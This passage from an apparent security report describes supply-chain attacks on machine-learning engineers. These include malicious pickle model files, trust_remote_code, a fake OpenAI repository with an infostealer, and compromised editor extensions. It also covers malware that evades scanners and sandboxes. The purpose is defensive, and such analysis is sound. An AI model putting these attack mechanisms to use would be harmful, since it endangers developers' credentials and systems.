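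Notebooks are also harder to check than ordinary code. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) cites an estimate that about 36% of notebooks on GitHub had not been run from top to bottom, so someone reading down the page may not be following the steps that produced the results. Versions are also hard to compare because the file stores images and other output beside the code. A redrawn chart can show up as thousands of changed lines, with one changed line of code among them.

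Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, studied both notebooks and the software that serves them. They collected 8,647 notebooks from active GitHub projects and 1,038 popular ones from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, and found no security issues in them. In the serving software, they identified 62 security-related changes. Most fixed flaws, but some loosened protections to make Jupyter easier to set up. Seventeen of the changes concerned access control, and 14 concerned cross-site request forgery, in which another web page open in the same browser sends commands to the notebook server.

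The clean result for documents is weak evidence about malicious notebooks. Jiang and colleagues started from the 1,000 notebook projects with the most stars on GitHub, but a malicious notebook is more likely to be in a new repository with few stars. They examined 230 bugs by hand to classify ordinary mistakes, and searched systematically for security problems only in the serving software. A cell that reads an SSH key and sends it elsewhere would also not count as a vulnerability, because Jupyter is designed to run whatever is in the cell.

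Flaws in the software that serves notebooks can break the rule about opening them. GitHub's April advisory, *Jupyter Notebook Vulnerable to Authentication Token Theft via CommandLinker XSS* (2026), describes a malicious notebook with a control that looks like part of Jupyter. One click on it gives the attacker the user's login token, which lets them read files, run code and open a terminal. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42557* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, covers a similar fault in JupyterLab, the newer Jupyter interface, where one click on a button in saved output could run code. By 14 May the US cybersecurity agency had recorded no exploitation of this fault. NVD's *CVE-2026-73415* describes a third flaw, which involved a crafted image that the user opened in JupyterLab and then in a new browser tab.

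All three flaws required a click, and Jupyter's developers have fixed them. An engineer with an up-to-date version can open a stranger's notebook to read it at little risk. The risk is greater once she runs a cell. If the Jupyter server is on a shared cluster, the code runs there under her account.

### Custom model code

Some models need their own code. Engineers usually load models with transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, which contains code for hundreds of model designs. The library reads the design's name and dimensions from a configuration file in the model's repository, builds the model, and fills in the weights. It has no code for a newly invented kind of layer, so researchers who invent one can put Python files beside the weights and specify in the configuration file which ones the library should use.

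By default, the transformers library won't run those files. The user permits it by adding `trust_remote_code=True` to the line that loads the model. The library then downloads the Python files and runs them under the user's account, with no isolation from the user's other files. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't remove this risk, because it comes from the Python files.

Engineers can easily give permission without much thought, because the publisher's example often includes the setting and an engineer who wants to try the model copies the example. If she puts the setting in a team's evaluation script that takes the model's name as an input, the script will run any code that comes with the models people test with it. The setting also tends to stay in scripts after it is no longer needed. Hugging Face may add a popular design to the library a few months later, but a script that still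 has the setting will generally keep running the publisher's version.

Every Hugging Face repository keeps a history, so an engineer can request one exact revision. Later changes then don't reach her, whether they come from the publisher or from an intruder who has taken over the publisher's account. If a configuration file points to Python files in a second repository, she has to set that repository's revision separately, with a setting called `code_revision`. These measures don't help if the code was already malicious when she chose it.

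### Insecure code and malicious code on five platforms

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted repositories with custom model code on five platforms.

| Platform | Share with custom model code | Repositories with it | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
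| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

That makes about 46,000 repositories. The figure is approximate because, on the three large platforms, the researchers identified custom code by a tag or by file names, and a repository can contain such a file without needing it to load the model. They also counted repositories rather than downloads. Most of the two million models on Hugging Face have few users, while some very popular ones came with custom code, including DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. An engineer who tries new models as they appear will therefore probably encounter the setting more than 1.74% of the time.

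The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues connect the peak to Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, but Qwen3 came out on 29 April, so it can account for very little of that month's total.

The researchers then searched the code for insecure code, which has a weakness that someone else could exploit, usually because the author was careless, and for malicious code, which was written to do harm. To avoid counting files that never run, they kept only the Python files that the loading process could reach, which were 67,009 of 128,487.

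Bandit, a program that looks for insecure patterns in Python code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its findings there were assert statements, which stop a program when a condition is false and do no harm to someone loading a model. Semgrep, a second checker, flagged 4.6%, and its findings were more serious. The most common weakness was unsafe loading of saved objects, mostly through pickle. Bandit also found 3,803 places where code unsafely downloaded something else from Hugging Face, typically without pinning it to a fixed revision. An engineer who has pinned a model may therefore still run code that fetches an unpinned one.

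Siddiq and colleagues searched for malware with YARA, which compares files with patterns taken from known malicious programs. It found matches in 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 7%. However, 83% of the matches were for a 3D-drawing file format, and the next most common were names of virtual-machine software. They concluded that the matches were not clear evidence of malware. They also tried several scanners that Hugging Face uses, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading.

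The study found a good deal of careless code but no confirmed attacks. YARA can find only what someone has already described. The researchers also couldn't count repositories that had already been removed, because Hugging Face scans each upload and takes down malware that people report. The result makes it unlikely that many repositories contained well-known malware in their custom code. It doesn't rule out a few new attacks, which would still matter because an intruder may need only one convincing repository.

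As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution. None of the five fully isolated custom code while it ran. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean anyone has checked their code.

The researchers also read 612 developer discussions about the setting. Some developers thought it only let the library read descriptive information about a model, a belief that would give them no reason to hesitate before turning it on. Others confused it with choosing a revision. Developers who did understand it sometimes copied the repository and edited the files by hand to avoid using it. The discussions can't show how common each belief is, because most people who post in an issue tracker have a problem.

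### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its Hugging Face repository is openai/privacy-filter. By early May the site also had a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this second repository had reached the site's list of trending projects and carried an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords, keys and session tokens. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the malware on 7 May, gives the fullest account in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

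The impostors copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but changed the instructions, telling users to clone the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. The `loader.py` script first printed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command led to the infostealer through two more downloads. Because the command was on another site, the intruders could change what the script did without editing the repository.

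The malware worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS, which a large share of machine-learning engineers use, the hidden command failed without an error message. On Windows, the malware collected browser passwords and session tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, and screenshots. It also contained labels for SSH and VPN files. An SSH file could include the key to a training cluster, although HiddenLayer reported no case of an intruder using such a key to enter one.

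The victims ran the script themselves, following the instructions. The attack didn't use `trust_remote_code`, so refusing custom model code would not have protected them. Siddiq and colleagues' method would probably have missed the attack, because `loader.py` is not among the file names they treated as starting points.

The repository's popularity was mostly fake. It showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two automatic patterns, and it considers the download count almost certainly inflated as well. No one has published a number of victims, and the download count is not a reliable estimate of it. For an engineer judging the repository, the owner's name before the slash was a better guide than either count.

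HiddenLayer found six more repositories from another account with nearly the same script. All dated from 24 April and had names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6, so these intruders were clearly targeting people who try new models. Other intruders use Hugging Face only to advertise. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Spaces, the site's hosted web demos, that promoted fake cheats for computer games, which machine-learning engineers have little reason to install at work.

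### Whether a container solves the problem

Trend Micro recommends opening job tests only in a disposable virtual environment, and calls this the most effective way to prevent the first infection. The same advice applies to research code. A container gives a program its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to break out of. If the victims of the fake OpenAI repository had run it in a fresh virtual machine containing none of their data, the infostealer would have found no passwords or keys to take.

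Malicious code rarely has to break out of a container, because engineers share so much with it. The most dangerous thing to share is the home folder, which holds the SSH keys and cloud credentials. Apptainer, a container program that many research clusters use, shares the home folder by default. If the container can also write to the folder, malicious code can add a command to a shell startup file, and the command will run outside the container the next time the engineer opens a terminal.

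Sharing even a single folder with a container can leak a credential. To avoid downloading large models again, engineers often share the folder where Hugging Face's tools keep them, but by default that folder also holds the user's Hugging Face access token. Sharing only the `hub` subfolder, as read-only, keeps the token out of the container and stops the downloaded code from altering models that other projects will load.

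A container can expose credentials even without a shared folder. VS Code's Dev Containers extension normally gives the container access to the SSH agent, the program that holds the engineer's unlocked keys. Code in the container can't copy the keys, but it can use them to log in elsewhere for as long as the connection lasts. Engineers also pass in tokens as environment variables so that a training script can download a model or report its progress, and every program in the container can normally read them. Using a short-lived, read-only token made for that one experiment limits the loss. VS Code also automatically trusts a running container when the user attaches to it, so Restricted Mode gives no protection there.

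Giving a container access to a GPU creates a risk that most software developers don't face. To let a container use an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA's software gives it access to the driver, which runs in the kernel that the container shares with the host. In 2024 and 2025 NVIDIA fixed two serious flaws in the toolkit that sets up this access. Either could let a malicious container image, the bundle of files a container starts from, take control of the host. Because the attack was in the image, running a stranger's code in an image from a trusted source would have avoided both flaws. Engineers would still have been exposed if they used an image from the researchers who published the code, which many repositories offer as the easy option.

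A virtual machine can have a GPU to itself, but this is hard to set up on a laptop with only one GPU. On a Mac, Linux containers generally can't use the Apple GPU through PyTorch. Engineers who want GPU speed therefore run the code directly on the machine, and a sensible rule requiring containers ends up with exceptions for the most experimental code.

Containers can also reach the internet by default, and usually the company's internal network. An engineer can download everything first and cut the connection before she runs the code. This works when the repository lists what it needs, but research code often fetches data or another model while it runs. Allowing connections only to approved sites is more practical, and would have blocked the text-sharing site that the fake OpenAI repository depended on. This restriction won't reliably stop theft, because the approved sites will almost certainly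 include GitHub and Hugging Face, and malicious code can upload stolen files to an intruder's account on either.

A clean test run in a container or virtual machine doesn't show that code is safe to run on a real machine, although some engineers rely on it for that. Malware can detect the test environment and stay inactive. The fake repository's infostealer looked for signs of a virtual machine, and the malware Trend Micro studied avoided cloud sandboxes and automated build systems and ran only on real workstations.

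A rented cloud machine is often the best place to run unfamiliar code that needs a GPU. The engineer keeps her keys off the machine, blocks its access to the company's network, copies in only the data for the experiment and deletes the machine afterwards. She also gives it no cloud permissions, because code running on it can often request any credentials the provider has assigned to it. This costs a few dollars an hour and takes some extra time, which is reasonable for code that nobody on the team has read.

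The protection ends if she moves the experiment to the training cluster and runs it under her normal account, because the downloaded code can then read every checkpoint that she can. A separate account that can read only the experiment's data would keep the code isolated.

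## Loading model files stored in the pickle format

Loading model weights from a pickle file can run a stranger's code, even if the engineer has refused custom model code. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to train models, saves in pickle by default. Files ending in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin` usually contain pickle data, and so do files from joblib, the usual tool for saving simpler statistical models.

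### Why loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python follows them in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top. Most instructions only put a number or some text on the stack, or gather items into a list. But one kind imports a function from any module installed on the machine, and another calls a function already on the stack.

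Suppose a program saves the date 5 December 2026. Python's date objects come with a rule for rebuilding them, which is to call the function `date` with four bytes that encode the year, month and day. The file contains instructions to import `date` from the `datetime` module, put the four bytes on the pile, wrap them as arguments, call `date` with them, and return the result. When someone loads the file, Python follows these instructions and calls the function to recreate the date.

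When Python loads a pickle file, it calls the functions named in the file without checking that they are needed to rebuild the data. Whoever writes the file chooses the functions and their arguments, and Python's standard library includes functions that run operating-system commands. A command in a malicious file runs under the engineer's account before her program receives anything it could inspect. The file's remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model, so that nothing looks wrong.

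These instructions are a tiny part of a real model file. PyTorch's documentation page *Serialization semantics* describes the file as a zip archive. Inside it, a small pickle file rebuilds the model's structure, and separate files hold the numbers. A 14-gigabyte checkpoint may contain only kilobytes of pickle, so a few extra instructions don't visibly change its size.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 so that people could share weights without this risk. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each array of weights. The rest of the file contains the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling functions, so its safety doesn't depend on recognising which functions are dangerous.

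To store the same date in safetensors, a program would write three numbers, and the program reading them would already have to know that they were a year, a month and a day. Likewise, a safetensors file has no instructions for building the model, so those have to come from the engineer's library or from custom model code.

The guarantee holds only if the loader has no serious bugs. Independent auditors have examined the format, and it is simple enough to make such bugs unlikely. In April 2026 Hugging Face handed Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation (*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). The foundation now oversees both Safetensors and PyTorch, but the move did not by itself change what PyTorch's save command writes.

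### How many popular models use pickle

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the formats in use on Hugging Face at ten dates over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last date, March 2025, there were 16,661 such repositories, of which 44.9% contained pickle files and 21% contained only pickle. The 21% figure may be low, because the study also counts 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the March total.

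Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month, and repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion. The larger number is a poor measure of how often people load pickle files, because Hugging Face's transformers library normally loads the safetensors file when a repository has both. Publishers keep the pickle copy for older software.

Newer repositories use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, using a similar download threshold. The 44.9% from Kellas and colleagues also covers older repositories, and old models can stay popular for years, so the two figures don't show that the share fell by that much. But the lower figure suggests that most people who publish a successful new model now avoid pickle. Prominent exceptions include files from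 NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, of which OpenAI's is the most popular, with 7.2 million downloads a month.

Some pickle files are left over from training. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 published with a pickle file of training settings. An engineer who only wants to run the model has no reason to open that file.

### Weights-only loading

PyTorch can also restrict what a pickle file does. In weights-only mode, its load command replaces Python's pickle reader with a stricter one, which imports nothing new and calls only functions on a fixed list. The list covers what PyTorch needs to rebuild arrays of weights and a few simple types of data. Any instruction to call something else stops the load with an error. A checkpoint with its training day stored as a date object would fail too, because `date` isn't on the list.

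PyTorch's weights-only loading mode was optional from 2022 and became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki described ordinary pickle loading as inherently unsafe and expected the new default to improve safety incrementally. The improvement is only incremental because many loads don't use the new default. Joblib and Python's pickle module have their own load commands, which the change didn't affect. A research repository that pins an older PyTorch version gets the old default, and engineers often keep an old version because their compiled GPU packages need it.

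Some libraries also turn off weights-only loading. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,500 of the most popular pickle-only repositories to see how many would need it off. They traced the instructions in the files without running them and got results for 1,426 repositories. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that weights-only loading refuses. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. One of them holds a model made with flair, a library for analysing text. Flair's loading command turns off weights-only loading, so an engineer who follows the model's instructions may never learn that the protection existed.

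When an engineer calls PyTorch directly and the load fails, the error message lists two ways to get past the error. The first is to load the file again with the protection off, which, according to the message, will probably succeed but could run arbitrary code. The second is to allow only the function that caused the error. Both come with a warning to proceed only if the engineer trusts the source. An engineer who has just spent twenty minutes downloading a model will be tempted to turn the protection off.

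Permitting one function is much safer, if she knows what it does. PyTorch can list most of the functions a checkpoint needs before she loads it. A team can also set `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` on its machines, which turns the mode on for every PyTorch load, even where a library has turned it off. Flair models and some others will then stop working. The team can open those on an isolated machine and, where possible, save the weights again as safetensors.

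Weights-only loading has had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a file run code despite the restriction. Version 2.6 fixed it, but engineers who had turned the mode on before then had less protection than they thought. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* describes another, fixed in version 2.10, in which a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes a 30 January assessment by the US cybersecurity agency that recorded no exploitation.

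By October 2025, PyTorch's documentation had acknowledged that weights-only mode doesn't rule out memory corruption, though PyTorch tries to prevent it, and that the mode doesn't protect against a file built to crash the program.

### PickleBall

Weights-only loading applies one list of permitted functions to every model, so it rejects harmless models from libraries that need other functions. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the definition of the model. It permits the types of object that the model can contain, then does the same for those types until it finds no new ones. If a type has its own rule for rebuilding objects, as dates do, PickleBall permits the function in that rule.

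PickleBall produces a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For sentence-transformers, a library for comparing texts, it allowed 1,087 imports and 61 functions, although the models in the study needed only five imports and two functions. The lists therefore allow more than the models need, but they leave out the functions that malicious files normally use. When a file imports a name that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Many flair models load only because of this, since the missing objects are old training records that the models never use.

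The researchers tested PickleBall and weights-only loading on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. Both methods stopped every malicious file. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for weights-only loading. Weights-only loading did worse here than in the survey because the researchers chose libraries that add their own parts to a model.

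Of the 51 benign models that PickleBall did not load, 44 were YOLO models, whose files and library code use inconsistent names for the same modules. Excluding YOLO models, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 benign models (96%), compared with 157 (83%) for weights-only loading.

PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and it barely slowed loading. It has to repeat the analysis only when the library changes. But the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, so the system still needs work before an ordinary team could rely on it. It also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack, but none of the 82 malicious files they collected from earlier studies had been written to get around PickleBall.

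### Scanning

A scanner inspects a model file and reports anything suspicious, usually before anyone loads the file. ModelScan and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, compare the functions in the file with a list of dangerous ones, so they miss attacks that use unlisted functions. They also raise false alarms, because harmless models use some of the listed functions. YOLO models, for example, often need `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object and is also useful to attackers.

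Another kind of scanner runs the model in isolation and monitors what it does. ModelTracer works this way. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduced another such scanner, ModelShield, which raises an alarm only when a series of actions amounts to an attack, such as reading an SSH key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. ModelShield monitors the model both during loading and in use. Monitoring use matters because 19 of the 41 malicious models it later found on Hugging Face did nothing harmful until someone used them.

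Ali and Case tested ModelShield and several other scanners on the PickleBall files. The table combines their results with those of Kellas and colleagues.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Benign files refused or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only loading | Restricts loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 | 91 |
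| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model | 44 | 0 |

ModelShield's score looks poor partly because many of the files labelled malicious do no harm. When Ali and Case ran them, 23 ran to the end without doing anything malicious, and 16 of those only printed a message. Four more were broken, and one contained no attack, as Qin and colleagues also found. The other nine files ModelShield missed needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. By Ali and Case's standard, at most 56 of the 84 files could have done harm.

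This barely weakens PickleBall's perfect score, because a file that calls an unnecessary function to print a message tests the same barrier as one that does so to steal a key. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the 84 files to estimate how dangerous Hugging Face is.

False alarms are the main practical problem with scanners that read files. Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle files in their sample with a valid Hugging Face scan result. Hugging Face had marked 2,998 of them, about a third, as "caution" and 21 as "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Ali and Case ran the file-reading scanners on 10,000 models, and together the scanners flagged 565, of which eight were malicious. The other 98.6% were false alarms, and an engineer who sees that many may well ignore the next warning.

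Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, does better by looking at how a file uses a suspicious function. It follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, extracts the relevant steps and has a language model judge them. On the researchers' collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious files, it missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign files. That is a large improvement, but most alarms would still be false when attacks are rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, scanning 10,000 files would produce ten real alarms and about 70 false ones.

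A clean scan doesn't prove that a file is safe either. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) found that malicious pickle files can evade ten leading scanners and the checks on four model hubs. Scanning is still worth doing on a hub, where it can remove known malware for everyone. An engineer loading a file gets more protection from safetensors or, if that isn't available, from weights-only loading in an up-to-date PyTorch, because neither has to recognise the attack.

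### How often the files are malicious

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Ali and Case call only two of them real-world malware. The other 39 took actions such as starting a program or opening a network connection, and many were probably security researchers' tests.

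One of the two gave an intruder remote control of the machine that loaded it. Its repository claimed to hold a version of the Qwen2 language model, which should have needed about 300 megabytes, but the weights file was only 10 kilobytes, visibly too small to contain the model. The repository was up for three days and had been downloaded 108 times before ModelShield flagged it. The other imitated a small add-on for an existing model and sent information about the machine, including environment variables, to outside servers.

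By 19 August ModelShield had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which were real malware. That brings the total to four cases of real malware in about 369,000 models, or roughly one in 92,000. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models among the 10,000 that the other scanners also checked, and it can't detect attacks written for Windows. The scans also included models in safe formats, so the rate among pickle files alone must be higher than one in 92,000.

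Few people seem to have loaded these files. One of those found in August had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, but most were probably automated, since hardly anyone could have heard of it yet. Even with automated downloads included, the counts are far below the 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions.

Intruders have also used pickle to hide malware inside packages. On 19 May 2025 someone published three packages on PyPI, presenting them as tools for using Alibaba's AI services. ReversingLabs, a security company, found that two of them contained a PyTorch model with an infostealer that collected details of the user and machine, including Git settings. The packages stayed up for less than a day and had about 1,600 downloads. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* independently reported the same campaign.

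In that case, the package loaded the model from its `__init__.py` file, so the victims had not set out to load a stranger's model. The same file could have run the malicious code directly, so putting the code in a model only helped the intruders hide it. ReversingLabs points out that security tools were just beginning to look inside model files. Weights-only loading wouldn't have been a reliable defence, because a malicious package can switch it off. Blocking releases less than three days old would have kept the packages out.

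The risk from pickle is therefore small for an engineer who downloads well-known models from their original publishers. It is greater for someone who tries new uploads from unknown accounts, particularly with an old version of PyTorch or a library that turns the protection off. Even then, intruders may have little need for pickle, since the fake OpenAI repository used an ordinary script.

Pickle may pose a greater risk inside a company, where engineers load one another's checkpoints without suspicion. mikaylagawarecki argued for the new default by citing an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who reportedly attacked training jobs on a large cluster by putting malicious code in checkpoints, among other methods. ByteDance confirmed in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with training, but said online accounts exaggerated the damage.

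An intruder who can write to a team's checkpoint folder could also hide code in a checkpoint. The code would run under the account of whoever next resumed training from that checkpoint, possibly with access that the intruder lacked. Scanning downloads from Hugging Face would not catch this, because the file was not downloaded from there. To guard against this, a team can save its weights as safetensors and load the rest of each checkpoint in weights-only mode, which usually works because the rest is also mostly arrays of numbers.

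## Editor extensions and coding agents on the engineer's machine

An engineer who opens every stranger's repository in a virtual machine still runs third-party code through editor extensions. These run inside a program such as VS Code or Cursor and add features such as notebook support. A coding agent is an AI system, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, that reads files, installs packages and runs commands with the engineer's permissions. Some agents are installed as editor extensions.

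### How an extension differs from a dependency

A project's requirements list its dependencies, and its lock file can pin their versions. Neither covers editor extensions, which are installed in the editor and can run in every project the engineer opens. Extensions also contain third-party code that the marketplace's records don't list, as *Software Dark Matter* (2026) points out, so a company that searches those records for a known bad package can miss it.

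According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, start other programs and connect to the internet. The editor asks whether the user trusts a publisher when she first installs one of its extensions. It doesn't ask again at each update, so the prompt doesn't protect her if an intruder later takes over the publisher.

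Many machine-learning engineers edit files on the cluster through VS Code's remote mode, which runs part of the editor and many of its extensions on the remote machine. A malicious extension there runs under the engineer's cluster account, so it doesn't need to find a key to reach the cluster.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 5.6% of 52,000 VS Code extensions, or about 2,900, behaved suspiciously. Suspicious behaviour is a loose category, so the number of malicious extensions is probably much smaller. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a clearer case, in which 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace for VS Code and related editors, all contacted the same domain. Nineteen of them collected details that identified the victim's repositories and build systems.

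### The GitHub intrusion of May 2026

The best-documented extension attack began with Nx Console, a legitimate extension with 2.2 million installs. Nx is a toolkit for managing large software projects. Hsu's postmortem for Nx (2026) describes the first half of the attack almost minute by minute.

At 20:43 UTC on 11 May, an Nx contributor installed the dependencies of an outside project. One was a malicious TanStack package, published 77 minutes earlier. The project had a seven-day delay on new releases, which should have blocked the package. But it pinned an old version of its installer, pnpm, that didn't support the setting and ignored it without a warning. A team that relies on such a delay should test it by trying to install a package published that day.

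The malware took the contributor's token for GitHub's command-line tool. Fifty seconds after the install began, the intruder used the token to push a commit designed to steal the organisation's secrets, and then deleted records of automated runs. The token appears in Nx's logs until 16 May, but nobody noticed.

On 18 May at 12:30 UTC, the intruder published Nx Console 18.95.0 under the contributor's name. Any core contributor could release a new version alone, and the upload passed Microsoft's automated checks. Six minutes later, a maintainer who wasn't expecting a release saw a routine notification email. The maintainer withdrew the version after it had been on Microsoft's marketplace for about 18 minutes. The Open VSX registry sends no such email, and the version stayed there for 36 minutes.

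The extension worked normally, but on startup it also ran a command that fetched a credential stealer from a commit planted in Nx's official repository. According to a researcher at OX Security quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the intruder had disguised the command as routine setup for MCP, a standard for connecting AI agents to other tools. The stealer looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and the contents of an unlocked 1Password session.

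Microsoft counted 28 installs, while Nx recorded about 6,000 activations. Nx suspects that Microsoft's count leaves out updates. That would explain much of the gap, since most people would have received the new version automatically. One person can also activate an extension several times, so the 6,000 figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

One victim was a GitHub employee, and GitHub says in its *Investigation update* (2026) that it detected and contained the compromise of the employee's device on 18 May. It calls the intruder's claim of about 3,800 stolen repositories "directionally consistent" with its own findings. If the copying stopped when GitHub contained the attack, the intruder copied thousands of private repositories less than a day after infecting the workstation.

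Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* says the intruder used stolen credentials to move through GitHub's build systems, and Sophos, a security company, says the intruder then cloned the repositories. GitHub's statement doesn't identify the credentials or explain why they gave such broad access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) says the repositories held source code and internal configuration data. GitHub found no evidence that the theft affected customer information stored outside its internal repositories, though some of those repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. GitHub replaced its most important secrets within about a day and later replaced the key that signs the version of GitHub that customers run on their own servers. TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the attack, and Sophos says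 the group reportedly offered the data for sale for more than $50,000.

### Whether the attack goes back to TanStack

GitHub's statement confirms only the end of this chain. It mentions a poisoned third-party extension but does not name Nx Console or TanStack. GitHub's security chief, Alexis Wales, later named Nx Console (on 21 May, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center), and Nx's chief executive confirmed it. The link from Nx Console back to TanStack is Nx's own finding.

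That finding is convincing because Nx names the package and the minute it was installed, and its logs show an intruder using the contributor's token less than a minute later. It is still unclear how the intruder published the malicious release, because the logs last show the token in use two days earlier. The intruder may have taken a separate publishing key in the meantime, but Nx doesn't say so. GitHub has promised a fuller report, which could confirm the full sequence of events.

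### Delaying and approving extension updates

VS Code and related editors update extensions automatically by default. Few developers update by hand, so automatic updates get security fixes to them quickly, but they deliver an intruder's release just as quickly. An auto-update feature in Nx Console had already exposed some of the extension's users to an attack on Nx's packages in August 2025, according to Semgrep's *NX Compromised to Steal Wallets and Credentials* (2025).

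Since June 2026, VS Code has waited two hours before automatically installing a new extension version (GitHub, 2026). That delay is longer than either window in which the compromised Nx Console release was available. InfoQ (2026) criticises an exemption for trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, whose accounts are the most valuable to steal. A later version of VS Code made the length of the delay configurable, according to *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a user's request for Cursor to copy the feature.

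In a separate incident on 29 October, an intruder put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's own marketplace. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the intrusion started with a stolen access key for Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, to as many as 5,000 developers. Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that they gathered information about the machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from the victim's machine that an outsider can use to get back in. The extension on Anthropic's official channels was clean.

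A two-hour delay is too short for an attack like this one. A one-day delay might have failed too, if Cursor's marketplace showed the altered copies with the release dates of the genuine ones. Checking signatures is a better defence against files altered after release, but it wouldn't have stopped the bad Nx Console, which the marketplace accepted and signed like any other upload.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises high-security organisations to turn off automatic extension updates and allow only approved tools. Both measures matter, because a list that approves Nx Console by name would also have allowed version 18.95.0. Someone then has to review updates, and engineers will run old versions in the meantime. The measures are reasonable for people who can read valuable checkpoints, but probably excessive for everyone else.

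### What coding agents change

An agent can clone a repository, install its packages, hit an error and try different packages while the engineer is away. By default, most agents ask before they run a command, but users soon tire of being asked. VS Code's February 2026 release let users type `/yolo` to approve everything automatically.

More installs mean more chances of installing a malicious release. In the earlier example of a 100-person team, a bad version that stayed up for 46 minutes had a 62% chance of reaching at least one machine. If agents triple the number of installs and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 94%. A working three-day delay on every install keeps the chance at zero, regardless of how many installs the agents make.

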